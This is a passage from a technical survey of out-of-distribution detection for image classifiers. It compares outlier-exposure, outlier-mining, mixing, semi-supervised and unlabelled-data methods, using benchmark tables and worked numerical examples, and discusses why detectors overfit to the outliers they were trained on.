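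POEM, a 2022 method by Ming, Fan and Li, replaces this fixed ranking with posterior sampling, which maintains a probability distribution over the boundaries that fit the data so far. In each round, POEM draws one boundary from this distribution, selects outliers close to it, trains on them and updates the distribution. The draws vary where the boundary is uncertain, so the method tries a wider range of outliers.

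### In-distribution images among the outliers

Lei and colleagues measured the effect of ID images in the auxiliary data. They used half of CIFAR-10's training images as ID data and mixed images from the other half into outliers from CIFAR-100, keeping the auxiliary set at 50,000 images. The OE detector in the table uses the largest logit as its score.

| ID images in the auxiliary set | Outliers missed, OE | Outliers missed, MVOL | Classification accuracy, OE |
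|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 92.2% |
| 5% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 91.3% |
| 10% | 25.5% | 18.1% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 37.7% | 20.7% | 89.0% |

When half of the auxiliary images were ID, the contamination removed almost all the benefit of OE and lowered classification accuracy. OE had an AUROC of 90.2%, against 89.8% for a classifier trained without outliers, and an accuracy of 88.0%, against 91.4% for that classifier.

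An ideal network would suffer much less. If a share α of the auxiliary images is ID, and x is an ID image unlike any true outlier, the formula for p(i|x) in the previous section becomes

p(i|x) = 1/(1 + λα)

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, this is 0.87, so an ideal ten-class OE network would assign a confidence of about 0.88 to a clear picture of a truck and still only 0.10 to a clear outlier. The larger losses in practice must come from how real networks learn, perhaps because opposite targets for very similar images are hard to fit.

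MVOL, the method of Lei and colleagues, makes smaller corrections than OE. Its target for each class is the network's own current probability, capped at a small value ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the network gives an auxiliary image a probability of 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for each of nine other classes. The targets are then 0.10 for "truck" and 0.01 for each of the others, which add up to 0.19. The derivative of the loss with respect to the "truck" logit is 0.91 × 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.07, compared with 0.81 under OE. If the image really shows a truck, MVOL therefore pushes the network away from the correct answer much less than OE does.

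But MVOL makes the same weak correction when the image shows a school bus that the network mistakes for a truck, because it can't distinguish the two cases. The compromise worked well in these experiments, since MVOL did slightly better than OE even without contamination. WOODS, a method designed for contaminated collections, missed about 22% of outliers at every level in the table.

### Selecting for variety

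Mining can make the selected outliers less varied. Jiang and colleagues grouped 300K Random Images into six clusters and found that selecting the hardest outliers took nearly twice as many from one cluster as from another. Their own method, Diverse Outlier Sampling (DOS), looks for hard outliers in many different clusters. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the network's feature vector for each outlier in a group of candidates.
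2. Scale every vector to length one. Otherwise long vectors, which tend to come from confident predictions, would dominate the clustering.
3. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are outliers in a training batch, which is 64 in the main experiments.
4. Select the outlier in each cluster with the lowest probability for the background class.
5. Train on the selected outliers together with a batch of ID images.

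The table compares ways of selecting outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

| Selection | 300K Random Images | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a background class | 39.9% | 7.6% |
| Hardest outliers (NTOM) | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| Posterior sampling (POEM) | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| Hardest in each cluster (DOS) | 24.4% | 3.2% |

NTOM did worse than random selection with both collections, so the benefit of mining that Chen and colleagues found does not hold in every set-up. NTOM failed much more severely with energy margins as the loss and 300K Random Images as the outliers, missing 84.7% of test outliers, compared with 37.7% for random selection and 29.4% for DOS.

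Clustering took about 12% of each training step's time, but DOS needed fewer epochs to reach its best performance. DOS also depended little on the size of the outlier collection. With ten ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 990 as outliers, cutting the collection to a quarter raised the share missed only from 20.7% to 22.0%.

### Mixing images to make new outliers

A developer can also add variety by combining images. MixOE blends ID images with outliers, pixel by pixel, so that the network sees a gradual transition from one to the other. DiverseMix, the method of Yao and colleagues, blends outliers with other outliers:

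1. Draw a batch of outliers and pair them at random.
2. Score each one with the current network, where a higher score means more like ID data.
3. Apply a softmax to the two scores in each pair to get weights s₁ and s₂ that add up to one.
4. Draw a mixing proportion a from a Beta distribution with parameters αs₁ and αs₂, where α is a constant. The average of this distribution is s₁.
5. Train on the image a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂ as an outlier.

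If the two scores are 2 and 1 and the softmax has a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. On average, the first outlier, which the network is currently worse at rejecting, then makes up 73% of the mixture.

With ImageNet-RC as the auxiliary outliers, a CIFAR-100 detector missed 16.3% of test outliers without mixing, 12.6% with ordinary random mixing and 8.5% with diverseMix. In the same paper, MixOE missed 27.7%, more than plain OE's 19.5%.

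Yao and colleagues support their method with an upper bound on a detector's error on test data. With M training examples, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + reducible error + distribution-shift error + model complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)) + β

Here β is a constant related to the ideal detectors. The reducible error measures how far the detector is from an ideal one for the training data, and successful training brings it close to zero.

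The distribution-shift error is the important term. It is the most that a detector can disagree with an ideal detector on the test data while still being ideal on the ID data and the auxiliary outliers. More training on the same outliers can't reduce this error, because all the detectors that are ideal on the training data already fit it equally well. Adding new kinds of outlier can reduce it by ruling out some of those detectors.

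Suppose three detectors fit the training data perfectly but disagree with the ideal detector on 2%, 10% and 30% of the test data. The distribution-shift error is the largest of these, 30%. If the developer adds pictures of furniture to an outlier set of vehicles, and only the worst detector accepts them as in-distribution, that detector no longer fits the training data and the error falls to 10%. If training had already produced the best of the three, the new pictures would tighten the bound without improving the detector.

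The theorem is also narrower than the claim that diversity helps. Yao and colleagues define a more diverse set as one that contains all the original classes plus new ones, so the theorem can't be used to compare two unrelated collections, such as CIFAR-10 and a sample of web images. To apply it to mixing, they assume that a sufficiently even blend of two classes belongs to neither. That assumption doesn't rule out blends that resemble an ID class, which would also have to be excluded for the theorem to apply. The measured improvement is better evidence for diverseMix than the bound.

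### Comparing the methods in 2026

The published figures don't show whether DOS or diverseMix is better. Jiang et al. (DOS) and Yao et al. (diverseMix) both used a CIFAR-100 classifier of the same general design, ImageNet-RC as the outliers and the same six test sets. Yet POEM missed 6.9% of outliers in Jiang et al. and 15.1% in Yao et al., and plain OE missed 10.0% and 19.5%. Differences in training must account for much of this, so the 3.2% for DOS and the 8.5% for diverseMix are not comparable.

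In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared several of the older methods with their own, RecOE. They took auxiliary outliers from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and from a larger ImageNet collection for ImageNet-1K.

| Method | Outliers missed, CIFAR-10 | Outliers missed, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| OE | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| POEM | 17.8% | 67.8% |
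| MixOE | 13.6% | 70.1% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 36.3% |

POEM did worse than plain OE on both datasets, and MixOE was clearly worse on ImageNet-1K. More elaborate ways of selecting or creating outliers therefore don't reliably improve on random selection.

RecOE changes how the network represents the auxiliary outliers, not how they are selected. It learns two sets of directions in feature space, one for the ID data and one for the auxiliary outliers. For each input, it measures how much of the feature vector each set fails to reconstruct, giving the errors E_in and E_aux. The score, E_aux − E_in, is high for ID inputs. Training lowers E_in on ID data and E_aux on auxiliary outliers, and raises each error on the other kind of data. On ImageNet-1K, a version that modelled only the ID directions missed 38.2% of outliers. Modelling the auxiliary outliers as well reduced this by just 1.9 percentage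 points.

Shen and colleagues then took both kinds of training data from ImageNet-1K, with 100 classes as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers.

| Method | Outliers missed | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 69.2% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| RecOE | 63.6% | 80.8% | 78.9% |

RecOE missed fewer outliers than OE at the 95% threshold, but its AUROC was five points lower, so it must have done worse at other thresholds. Shen and colleagues take the experiment as a sign that RecOE does not depend solely on a diverse auxiliary collection. This is only partly convincing, because RecOE's advantage over OE in outliers missed shrank from 25.6 points to 5.6, and its advantage in AUROC disappeared. The number of ID classes also fell from 1,000 to 100, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the change came from the outliers.

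Yao and colleagues also took both kinds of data from ImageNet-1K, using 200 classes as ID data and the other 800 as outliers. Compared with MSP, plain OE reduced the share of near-OOD images missed from 70.4% to 59.1%, but barely changed the share of far-OOD images missed (54.5% against 55.0%). Outliers from the same source as the ID data share its style and differ mainly in content, so they may teach a network to separate similar classes without teaching it to detect images that look entirely different.

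## Training on outliers from the distribution that will be tested

Sometimes a developer knows what the outliers will be and can collect samples of them. For example, a factory that needs to reject cracked bottles can photograph cracked bottles. In this supervised regime, detection becomes ordinary binary classification. A deployed system also collects unlabelled data that contains both normal examples and outliers, and several methods try to learn from it.

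### The best rule for known outliers

If training and test outliers come from the same distribution, the best possible score is p(i|x), the probability that an input x is ID rather than one of the training outliers. To see why, suppose a developer accepts false alarms on up to 5% of ID inputs, and all inputs fall into four groups.

| Group | Share of ID inputs | Share of outliers | p(i\|x), with ID inputs and outliers equally common |
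|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60% | 0.02 |
| B | 4% | 30% | 0.12 |
| C | 15% | 9% | 0.63 |
| D | 80% | 1% | 0.99 |

Flagging groups A and B uses up the budget and catches 90% of the outliers. Flagging group B catches 7.5% of the outliers for each percentage point of false alarms, while flagging group C catches only 0.6%, so moving any of the budget to C or D would catch fewer outliers. The same reasoning works for every budget, so no other score can have a higher AUROC. Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

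A network with an explicit OOD class, called the background class in the earlier comparisons, estimates p(i|x) directly. If the developer also knows each outlier's type, the network can have one output per type, and p(i|x) is then the sum of the ID class probabilities. An ideal detector doesn't need the classifier's confidence as a safeguard when the outliers are known.

It is reasonable to assume that training and test outliers share a distribution when a stable process produces them, such as a machine that fails in a few recorded ways. Even then, the rule depends on how common each fault is. If 95% of the training outliers show cracks and 5% show missing labels, the best ranking for that mixture may not be the best once missing labels become common. A completely new fault is a more serious problem, because there is no guarantee that the rule will detect it.

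### A few labelled outliers and a pretrained network

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) describes two situations in which developers have known outliers. They may collect a few for a safety-critical application, or they may retrain a model continuously and add each outlier it detects to the training data.

They tested how many samples a detector needs, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Their network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It came with pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection, and they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. The procedure then has three steps:

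1. Compute the network's feature vectors for the CIFAR-100 training images and for a few images from each CIFAR-10 class.
2. Train a linear classifier on these vectors with 110 outputs, one for each class in the two datasets.
3. Score a new image by the sum of its probabilities for the 100 CIFAR-100 classes.

With one outlier image from each CIFAR-10 class, the training data contain ten outliers and 50,000 ID images. The method therefore repeats each outlier 500 times to match the 500 images in each CIFAR-100 class.

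| CIFAR-10 images per class | AUROC with fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 | AUROC without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 97.7% |

Without any outliers, the fine-tuned network reached 96.2% using the Mahalanobis distance. The best earlier result on this task was about 85%, so most of the progress came from the pretrained network. The ten labelled outliers then cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%.

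Part of that last improvement may come from learning how the two datasets define their classes. The CIFAR-10 class "automobile" contains many vans, while CIFAR-100 puts vans under "bus". A detector can learn from labelled examples that a van from one dataset counts as an outlier and a similar van from the other does not, but it cannot infer this without training on CIFAR-10.

Training on known outliers also helped with bacterial DNA sequences, where the ID data came from ten classes and the outliers came from 60 classes that scientists discovered later. One labelled sequence per outlier class raised the AUROC from about 77% to 84%, and 100 per class raised it to 88%.

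Fort and colleagues also tried giving a detector only the names of the outlier classes. They used CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts, without further training. CLIP measures how well an image matches each ID and outlier class name, and a softmax turns the matches into probabilities. The score is again the sum of the probabilities for the ID names.

| ID data | Test outliers | AUROC with ID names only | Outlier names added | AUROC with both |
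|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | The ten class names | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | The 100 class names | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.1% | "number" | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.9% | "number" | 99.95% |

The added labels have to describe the actual outliers. When they were just "the opposite of" each CIFAR-100 class name, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 61.4%, lower than with no added labels.

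These figures cannot be compared directly with those for OE. The 2018 OE detector for CIFAR-100 had an average AUROC of 87.9% over several test sets, without broad pretraining and with auxiliary outliers from a separate collection. The detector of Fort and colleagues reached 99.5% with ten images per class, but it started from a network trained on a vast range of photographs, was tested on a single set of outliers, and had labelled samples of those outliers. The version with names also relies on knowing in advance what the test outliers will be. A fair comparison would apply OE to the same pretrained network, with auxiliary outliers that share no classes with the test set.

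### An "upper bound" on apple leaves

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared an explicit OOD class with OE on a practical task. The ID data were 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes, one healthy and four diseased. All the detectors used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures that ImageNet classifiers get wrong with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers.

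For the explicit class, Shah gave the network a sixth output and trained each output to make its own yes-or-no decision instead of using a softmax. This network started from the ImageNet weights. The OE and energy-margin detectors started from the trained leaf classifier, and OE used a much lower learning rate.

| Method | Training outliers | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
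| Ordinary classifier with MSP | None | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Five yes-or-no outputs | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | ImageNet-O | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy margins | ImageNet-O | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Explicit OOD class | ImageNet-O | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The explicit class also had the highest classification accuracy, 94.4% against 93.6% for OE, averaged over the five leaf classes.

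Shah describes the explicit class as a sort of upper bound on performance when the developer knows the outlier distribution, and leaves it out of the comparison with the other methods. This description doesn't fit the experiment because, as Shah acknowledges, the training outliers were not cars, textures or flowers. The detector is therefore semi-supervised. OE and energy margins used the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers, so the explicit class had no extra information and belongs in the comparison, where it performs best. A supervised upper bound would have required training on samples from the three test datasets.

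The gap is still surprisingly large. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two methods alike, OE and a background class were about equally good on average, but here they differ by 17 points on flowers. The different starting points and learning rates may explain much of this. The yes-or-no outputs probably helped too, since they nearly doubled the AUROC on flowers even without training on outliers. Shah also made only small searches for good settings, so OE might do better with more tuning.

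A near-perfect score may also mean that the test was easy. Apple leaves are a narrow class of image, and a modest number of random photographs can be enough for a detector to learn to separate such a class from everything else. The test had no apple diseases outside the four known ones and no leaves from other crops, although Shah lists such leaves among the inputs a deployed system would meet.

The figures for the ordinary classifier need some caution because its AUROC on flowers is 41.5% in the results table but 58% in the discussion. The two values add up to nearly 100%, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score.

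### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

Labelled outliers are often unavailable, but any system in use receives a stream of unlabelled inputs. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, call these "wild" data and write their distribution as

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

where P_in is the ID distribution, P_out is the distribution of the outliers that the system meets, and π is their share of the mixture. The developer has labelled ID data and a sample from P_wild, but doesn't know which wild inputs are outliers.

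Their method, WOODS, trains a classifier and a detector together. It makes the detector accept as few wild inputs as possible, subject to two constraints:

- The detector may reject at most a share α of the labelled ID data.
- The classification loss on the labelled ID data may not exceed a limit τ.

This works because the share of wild inputs accepted is

(1 − π) × (share of ID inputs accepted) + π × (share of outliers accepted)

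Suppose a system has collected 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are outliers, and α is 5%. Two detectors each reject 450 of the 9,000 ID images, the most that α allows, and accept the other 8,550. If the first detector misses 400 outliers and the second misses 100, they accept 8,950 and 8,650 images in total. The developer can tell that the second detector is better by counting accepted images, without knowing which ones are outliers.

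The same idea applies to the ideal score. Dividing the density of the mixture by the ID density gives

p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = 1 − π + π p_out(x)/p_in(x)

The left side rises whenever p_out(x)/p_in(x) does. An ideal classifier trained to distinguish ID data from the mixture therefore ranks inputs in the same order as one trained to distinguish ID data from pure outliers. With unlimited data, the missing labels would not make detection worse.

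The ID examples in the wild mixture do matter when data are limited. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the detector's loss on outliers exceeds the best achievable value by at most a constant times (ε_n + ε_m)/π, where π is the fraction of outliers in the mixture, and ε_n and ε_m shrink as the numbers of ID and wild examples grow. If 5% of the mixture are outliers, this bound is 20 times as large as for pure outliers. The proof covers two classes and models of limited flexibility. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks are usually too flexible to meet that condition, so the proof supports the method but does not guarantee its performance.

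In practice, WOODS uses the energy score and flags an input when its energy is above zero. It replaces the yes-or-no counts with a smooth function that a network can learn from. Training starts from a finished classifier and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 128 labelled ID images and 128 wild images.
2. Compute the smoothed share of wild images accepted, plus a penalty if either constraint is broken, and change the weights to reduce the total.
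3. After each epoch, check both constraints on all the labelled data and adjust the penalties. If a constraint is still broken by more than a set tolerance, multiply the weight of its penalty by a factor such as 1.5.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested WOODS with half of CIFAR-100's training images as labelled ID data and the other half in the mixtures, with π at 0.1. In the matched condition, the mixture's outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers, so each test dataset had its own detector. In the other condition, the mixture's outliers came from 300K Random Images. All methods except MSP trained on the same mixtures. The table and all miss rates below show the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

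| Test outliers | MSP | OE, matched | WOODS, matched | OE, random images | WOODS, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 79.6% | 71.7% |
| Textures | 83.3% | 27.9% | 17.9% | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| Places365 | 82.8% | 60.2% | 37.9% | 78.5% | 64.2% |
| Average of five sets | 79.9% | 18.9% | 11.5% | 73.6% | 54.3% |

WOODS did better than OE in both conditions, but the source of the outliers mattered far more than the method. Matched outliers reduced the average by 43 percentage points for WOODS and 55 for OE. The matched detectors also trained for 100 epochs instead of 50, but the extra training is unlikely to explain such large differences.

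A mixture with only 10% of its images from the test outlier distribution was much more useful than a collection made up entirely of other outliers. When the auxiliary data consisted entirely of random images, WOODS missed 46.6% of outliers on average and OE missed 45.0%. WOODS loses its advantage when the auxiliary data contains no ID images, which suggests that the advantage comes from coping with the ID images in the mixture.

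Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose their settings using validation samples from P_out, which they knew to be outliers. This part of the experiment was less realistic, because a developer with only wild data would have to label some of it first.

WOODS can also be hard to train. When Shah applied it to the apple leaves, the weight of one penalty grew past 20 and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah stabilised training by capping that weight at 5, loosening α from 0.05 to 0.1, and cutting the learning rate for the penalties from 0.1 to 0.001. The resulting detector's AUROC on flowers was 76.2%, against 82.6% for OE. Both methods used the same ImageNet-O images as outliers, but for WOODS they were unlabelled and mixed with about as many leaves.

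### Sorting the mixture during training

WOODS never decides which wild inputs are outliers, but other methods try to sort the mixture and then train on the result. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced one such method, unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used Tiny ImageNet as the unlabelled data for CIFAR classifiers, although it contains many ID images, including several breeds of dog. OE would treat these ID images as outliers.

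In each epoch, UDG does the following:

1. Compute the network's features for all training images, labelled and unlabelled.
2. Divide the images into groups with similar features, using 1,000 groups for CIFAR-10.
3. If more than 80% of a group belongs to one labelled class, give that label to the group's unlabelled images and treat them as ID data.
4. Train on the remaining unlabelled images as outliers, with OE's uniform target.

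For example, if a group holds 45 labelled birds and five unlabelled images, the five are treated as birds for that epoch. The next epoch's grouping can correct mistakes. The network also learns to predict each image's group as a second task.

On CIFAR-10, filtering out the presumed ID images reduced the average share of outliers missed from 50.5% for OE to 40.9%, and also predicting the groups reduced it to 36.2%. Without the filtering, predicting the groups did not reduce it (51.4%). Classification accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 91.9% for OE and 94.9% for an ordinary classifier.

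Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that UDG sorts images before the network's features are good enough, and that the errors then feed into later epochs. Their method, predictive sample assignment (PSA), leaves doubtful images out:

1. Train on the labelled data alone for 30 epochs.
2. Compute the negative energy of every labelled image, which is higher for more typical ID images, and use two quantiles of these values as thresholds. For CIFAR-10, these are the 90th and 30th percentiles.
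3. In each later epoch, add unlabelled images above the upper threshold to the ID data, with the class that the network predicts. Treat those below the lower threshold as outliers and discard the rest.
4. After the last epoch, train again using the final selection.

PSA also uses a contrastive loss that treats all the selected outliers as one class and pushes them away from the ID classes.

| Method | Outliers missed, CIFAR-10 | Outliers missed, CIFAR-100 |
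|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with MSP | 58.3% | 81.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| UDG | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| PSA | 13.1% | 60.4% |

Discarding doubtful images clearly helped PSA on CIFAR-10, where it missed 20.5% of outliers without this step. But some of PSA's lead over UDG probably comes from the rest of the training, because an ordinary classifier missed 46.0% of outliers in Peng and colleagues' set-up and 58.3% in Yang and colleagues' set-up.

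PSA also sorts images less accurately than its results suggest. It sets its lower threshold so that 30% of the labelled CIFAR-10 images fall below it, which means many unlabelled ID images are likely to end up among the outliers. At the end of training, 80% of the images PSA had added to the ID data were ID, and 92.9% of its selected outliers were real outliers. The other 7.1% were about 6,400 ID images, more than three times the 1,897 that PSA had correctly added to the ID data. The method works here because ID images are a small part of Tiny ImageNet. In a deployed system where 90% of the inputs are ID, the same thresholds could fill the outlier set with ID images.

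Across the combinations of thresholds that Peng and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, the share of outliers missed ranged from 13.1% to 87.4%, depending on the thresholds. The reported result uses the best combination.

These benchmarks mix two regimes, because Tiny ImageNet's training images serve as the unlabelled data and other images from Tiny ImageNet are one of the six test sets. That test is close to the supervised regime, but without labels. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated UDG's average on CIFAR-10, since UDG missed 50.2% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, more than in any other test set, probably because many of them resemble CIFAR-10 images.

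### Past deployment data and the test inputs themselves

Suppose a hospital trains a detector on unlabelled scans from January to May and tests it on scans from July. The outliers may be of the same kinds, but the July scans are new. The score is a fair estimate of how the detector will do in August, provided the mix of outliers stays the same. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call this the stationary setting. If the hospital instead trains and tests the detector on the same July scans, the score measures only how well it can sort scans it already has.

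Zhou, Guo and colleagues designed *STEP* for developers with very few labels. They call the setting semi-supervised because most of the training data are unlabelled. For CIFAR-10, the training data are 250 labelled images, the other CIFAR-10 training images without labels, and unlabelled outliers. The test uses the same outlier images.

STEP first trains a network by contrastive learning on all of these images. The Mahalanobis distance would be a natural score, but 250 images are too few to estimate its covariance matrix well. Distances between close neighbours are more trustworthy than those between distant images, so STEP learns a projection P of the features from the close ones. For an image with features xᵢ, one of its 12 nearest neighbours xₙ and a random image xⱼ, the loss is

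max(0, ‖Pxᵢ − Pxₙ‖ − d(xᵢ, xₙ)) − ‖Pxᵢ − Pxⱼ‖

where d is the estimated Mahalanobis distance. The first term keeps neighbours together, and the second pushes random pairs apart. If chains of close neighbours connect the images within each class but not the ID images to the outliers, the two groups drift apart. The OOD score is the distance to the nearest class centre after projection.

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, STEP had an AUROC of 99.99% on cropped images from Tiny ImageNet and 95.6% on resized ones. Plain Mahalanobis distance with the same kind of contrastive features reached 91.0% on the resized images, which suggests that much of STEP's performance came from the features, which the network had learned partly from the test outliers.

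Sometimes a developer only needs to sort a fixed collection. One example from Zhou and colleagues is a set of web pages gathered by keyword, some of which are irrelevant. If the aim is to clean up that set, the score on those pages is the right measure. It is much weaker evidence of how well a detector will judge each new input as it arrives.

Zhou and colleagues also trained STEP with the resized Tiny ImageNet images and tested it on the cropped ones, and its performance stayed high. But both sets come from the same 10,000 photographs, so this mostly tested whether STEP still worked when the images were prepared differently.

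## Why detectors overfit to the outliers they have seen

A detector can reject almost every new image from the source of its training outliers and still accept most outliers from other sources. This matters most in the semi-supervised regime, where the test outliers always come from a different source. Using varied auxiliary outliers helps, but even millions of varied photographs can share a property that makes them easy to recognise.

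### The easiest cue

A discriminator only has to separate the ID data from the outliers in its training set. If one simple cue separates them, training does little to make the network learn anything else, and other outliers may lack that cue.

Suppose a discriminator uses two features of each image, u and v. The feature u reflects how the makers of the dataset resized the image, and v reflects what the image shows. ID images have u = 5 and v = 0.5, and the training outliers have u = −5 and v = −0.5. The discriminator computes the logit 2u + 0.2v, where a high value means ID. Training that starts with both weights at zero tends to produce this 10:1 ratio between the weights, because the two groups differ ten times as much in u as in v. The logit is 10.1 for ID images and −10.1 for the outliers. The loss on each image is about 0.00004, so further training barely changes the weights.

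New outliers might be resized in the same way as the ID images, so u = 5, but have unfamiliar content, so v = −0.5. Their logit is 9.9, and the discriminator gives them a 99.995% probability of being ID. If u varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC on these outliers is only about 56%. A detector that used v alone would separate them from the ID images perfectly. The developer would not notice the problem by testing on held-out images from the training outliers, because the resizing cue works on those too.

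Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that the features useful for detecting outliers also differ between real sets of outliers. They computed the 32 main directions of variation in the features of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, using the ID images together with one set of outliers, ImageNet-OOD. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to these directions made it better at detecting ImageNet-OOD but significantly worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

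In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "outlier" class. The network put bottles and cans in the outlier class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is an extreme case, because any practical auxiliary collection would contain far more than two kinds of outlier.

### OD-test: adding a third dataset

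Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a procedure called OD-test to measure this kind of overfitting. Testing a detector on new images from its training outliers takes two datasets, one ID and one of outliers. OD-test adds a third:

1. Choose an ID dataset and train whatever the method needs on it, such as a classifier.
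2. Choose a dataset of validation outliers, and use it with held-out ID images to set everything that is still adjustable.
3. Measure accuracy on ID test images and an equal number of outliers from a third dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every combination of outlier datasets and average the results.

A detector based on MSP has only a threshold to adjust in step 2, while a two-way classifier that separates ID images from outliers has every weight in the network to adjust.

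Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs, and two kinds of random noise. These gave 46 compatible pairs for the two-dataset test and 308 triplets for OD-test. The two-way classifier was almost perfect on the pairs, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the triplets, where guessing would give 50%. If it still accepted all the ID images, it must have caught only 36% of the new outliers.

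Shafaei and colleagues found that the two-dataset test generally overstated a method's accuracy more when the method could adapt more freely to the validation outliers. ODIN, which has only a few settings to tune, did best on large images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

To do well on OD-test, a detector must rank inputs well and use a threshold that works on the third dataset. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from thresholds that suited only the validation outliers, which is a separate problem from learning the wrong features.

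The test also disadvantages methods that train on outliers, because each detector trains on just one outlier dataset, which may contain only digits or noise. Shafaei and colleagues recommend using the widest possible variety of outliers in practice, but they assume that a network can't learn a reliable class for "none of these". Later results were better than this assumption suggests. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a background class with OpenImages as the outliers, the average share of outliers missed on CIFAR-10 fell from 53.0% to 18.8%.

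### Overfitting to millions of varied photographs

The results behind that average differ greatly between test sets. The table shows the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The score s1 is one minus the background probability, and s2 is the largest probability among the ten real classes.

| Test outliers | Ordinary classifier, MSP | Background class, s1 | Background class, s2 |
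|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages (new images) | 63.7% | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 76.0% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| SVHN | 47.9% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Smooth noise | 65.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 56.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 72.0% | 55.2% |

Training on OpenImages taught the network to reject faces, house numbers and noise, so it did learn something general. But under s1 it missed more CIFAR-100 images than a classifier trained without outliers.

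The two sets on which s1 failed come from the same source as the ID data, since both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-100 could be difficult because it contains many animals and vehicles, as the ID data does. Similar content is a weaker explanation for 80 Million Tiny Images, whose subjects are about as varied as those of OpenImages. Since s1 missed 56.4% of the images from 80 Million Tiny Images and 0.05% of those from OpenImages, it seems to have relied partly on how the images were collected or resized.

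Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained the detector with 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers. This time s1 had an AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-100, against 87.8% for an ordinary classifier, and 91.7% on OpenImages, against 83.2%. The ID data and the outliers shared a source, so the network couldn't use the source to tell them apart and probably had to learn more about content. The auxiliary collection must also have contained many images like those in CIFAR-100, which would have helped on that test but not on OpenImages.

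Images of house numbers are much worse training outliers for CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues used them to train a discriminator jointly with a classifier that shared its features, and got the following AUROCs.

| Test outliers | Discriminator alone, s1 | Discriminator and classifier, s2 |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (new images) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.2% | 88.5% |
| OpenImages | 48.6% | 82.4% |
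| Uniform noise | 38.6% | 99.7% |
| LSUN | 37.3% | 89.7% |

The discriminator detected house numbers perfectly but did worse than guessing on three of the other four sets. It had learned to recognise house numbers, so it scored images that looked less like house numbers than CIFAR-10 images do as more typical of the ID data. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this a form of overfitting to the outliers used in training.

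### How class confidence helps

The score s2 is more reliable on unfamiliar outliers because it multiplies p(i|x), the discriminator's probability that the input is ID, by the classifier's confidence. When the discriminator misclassifies such an outlier as ID, p(i|x) is close to 1, so the detector works about as well as an ordinary classifier with MSP.

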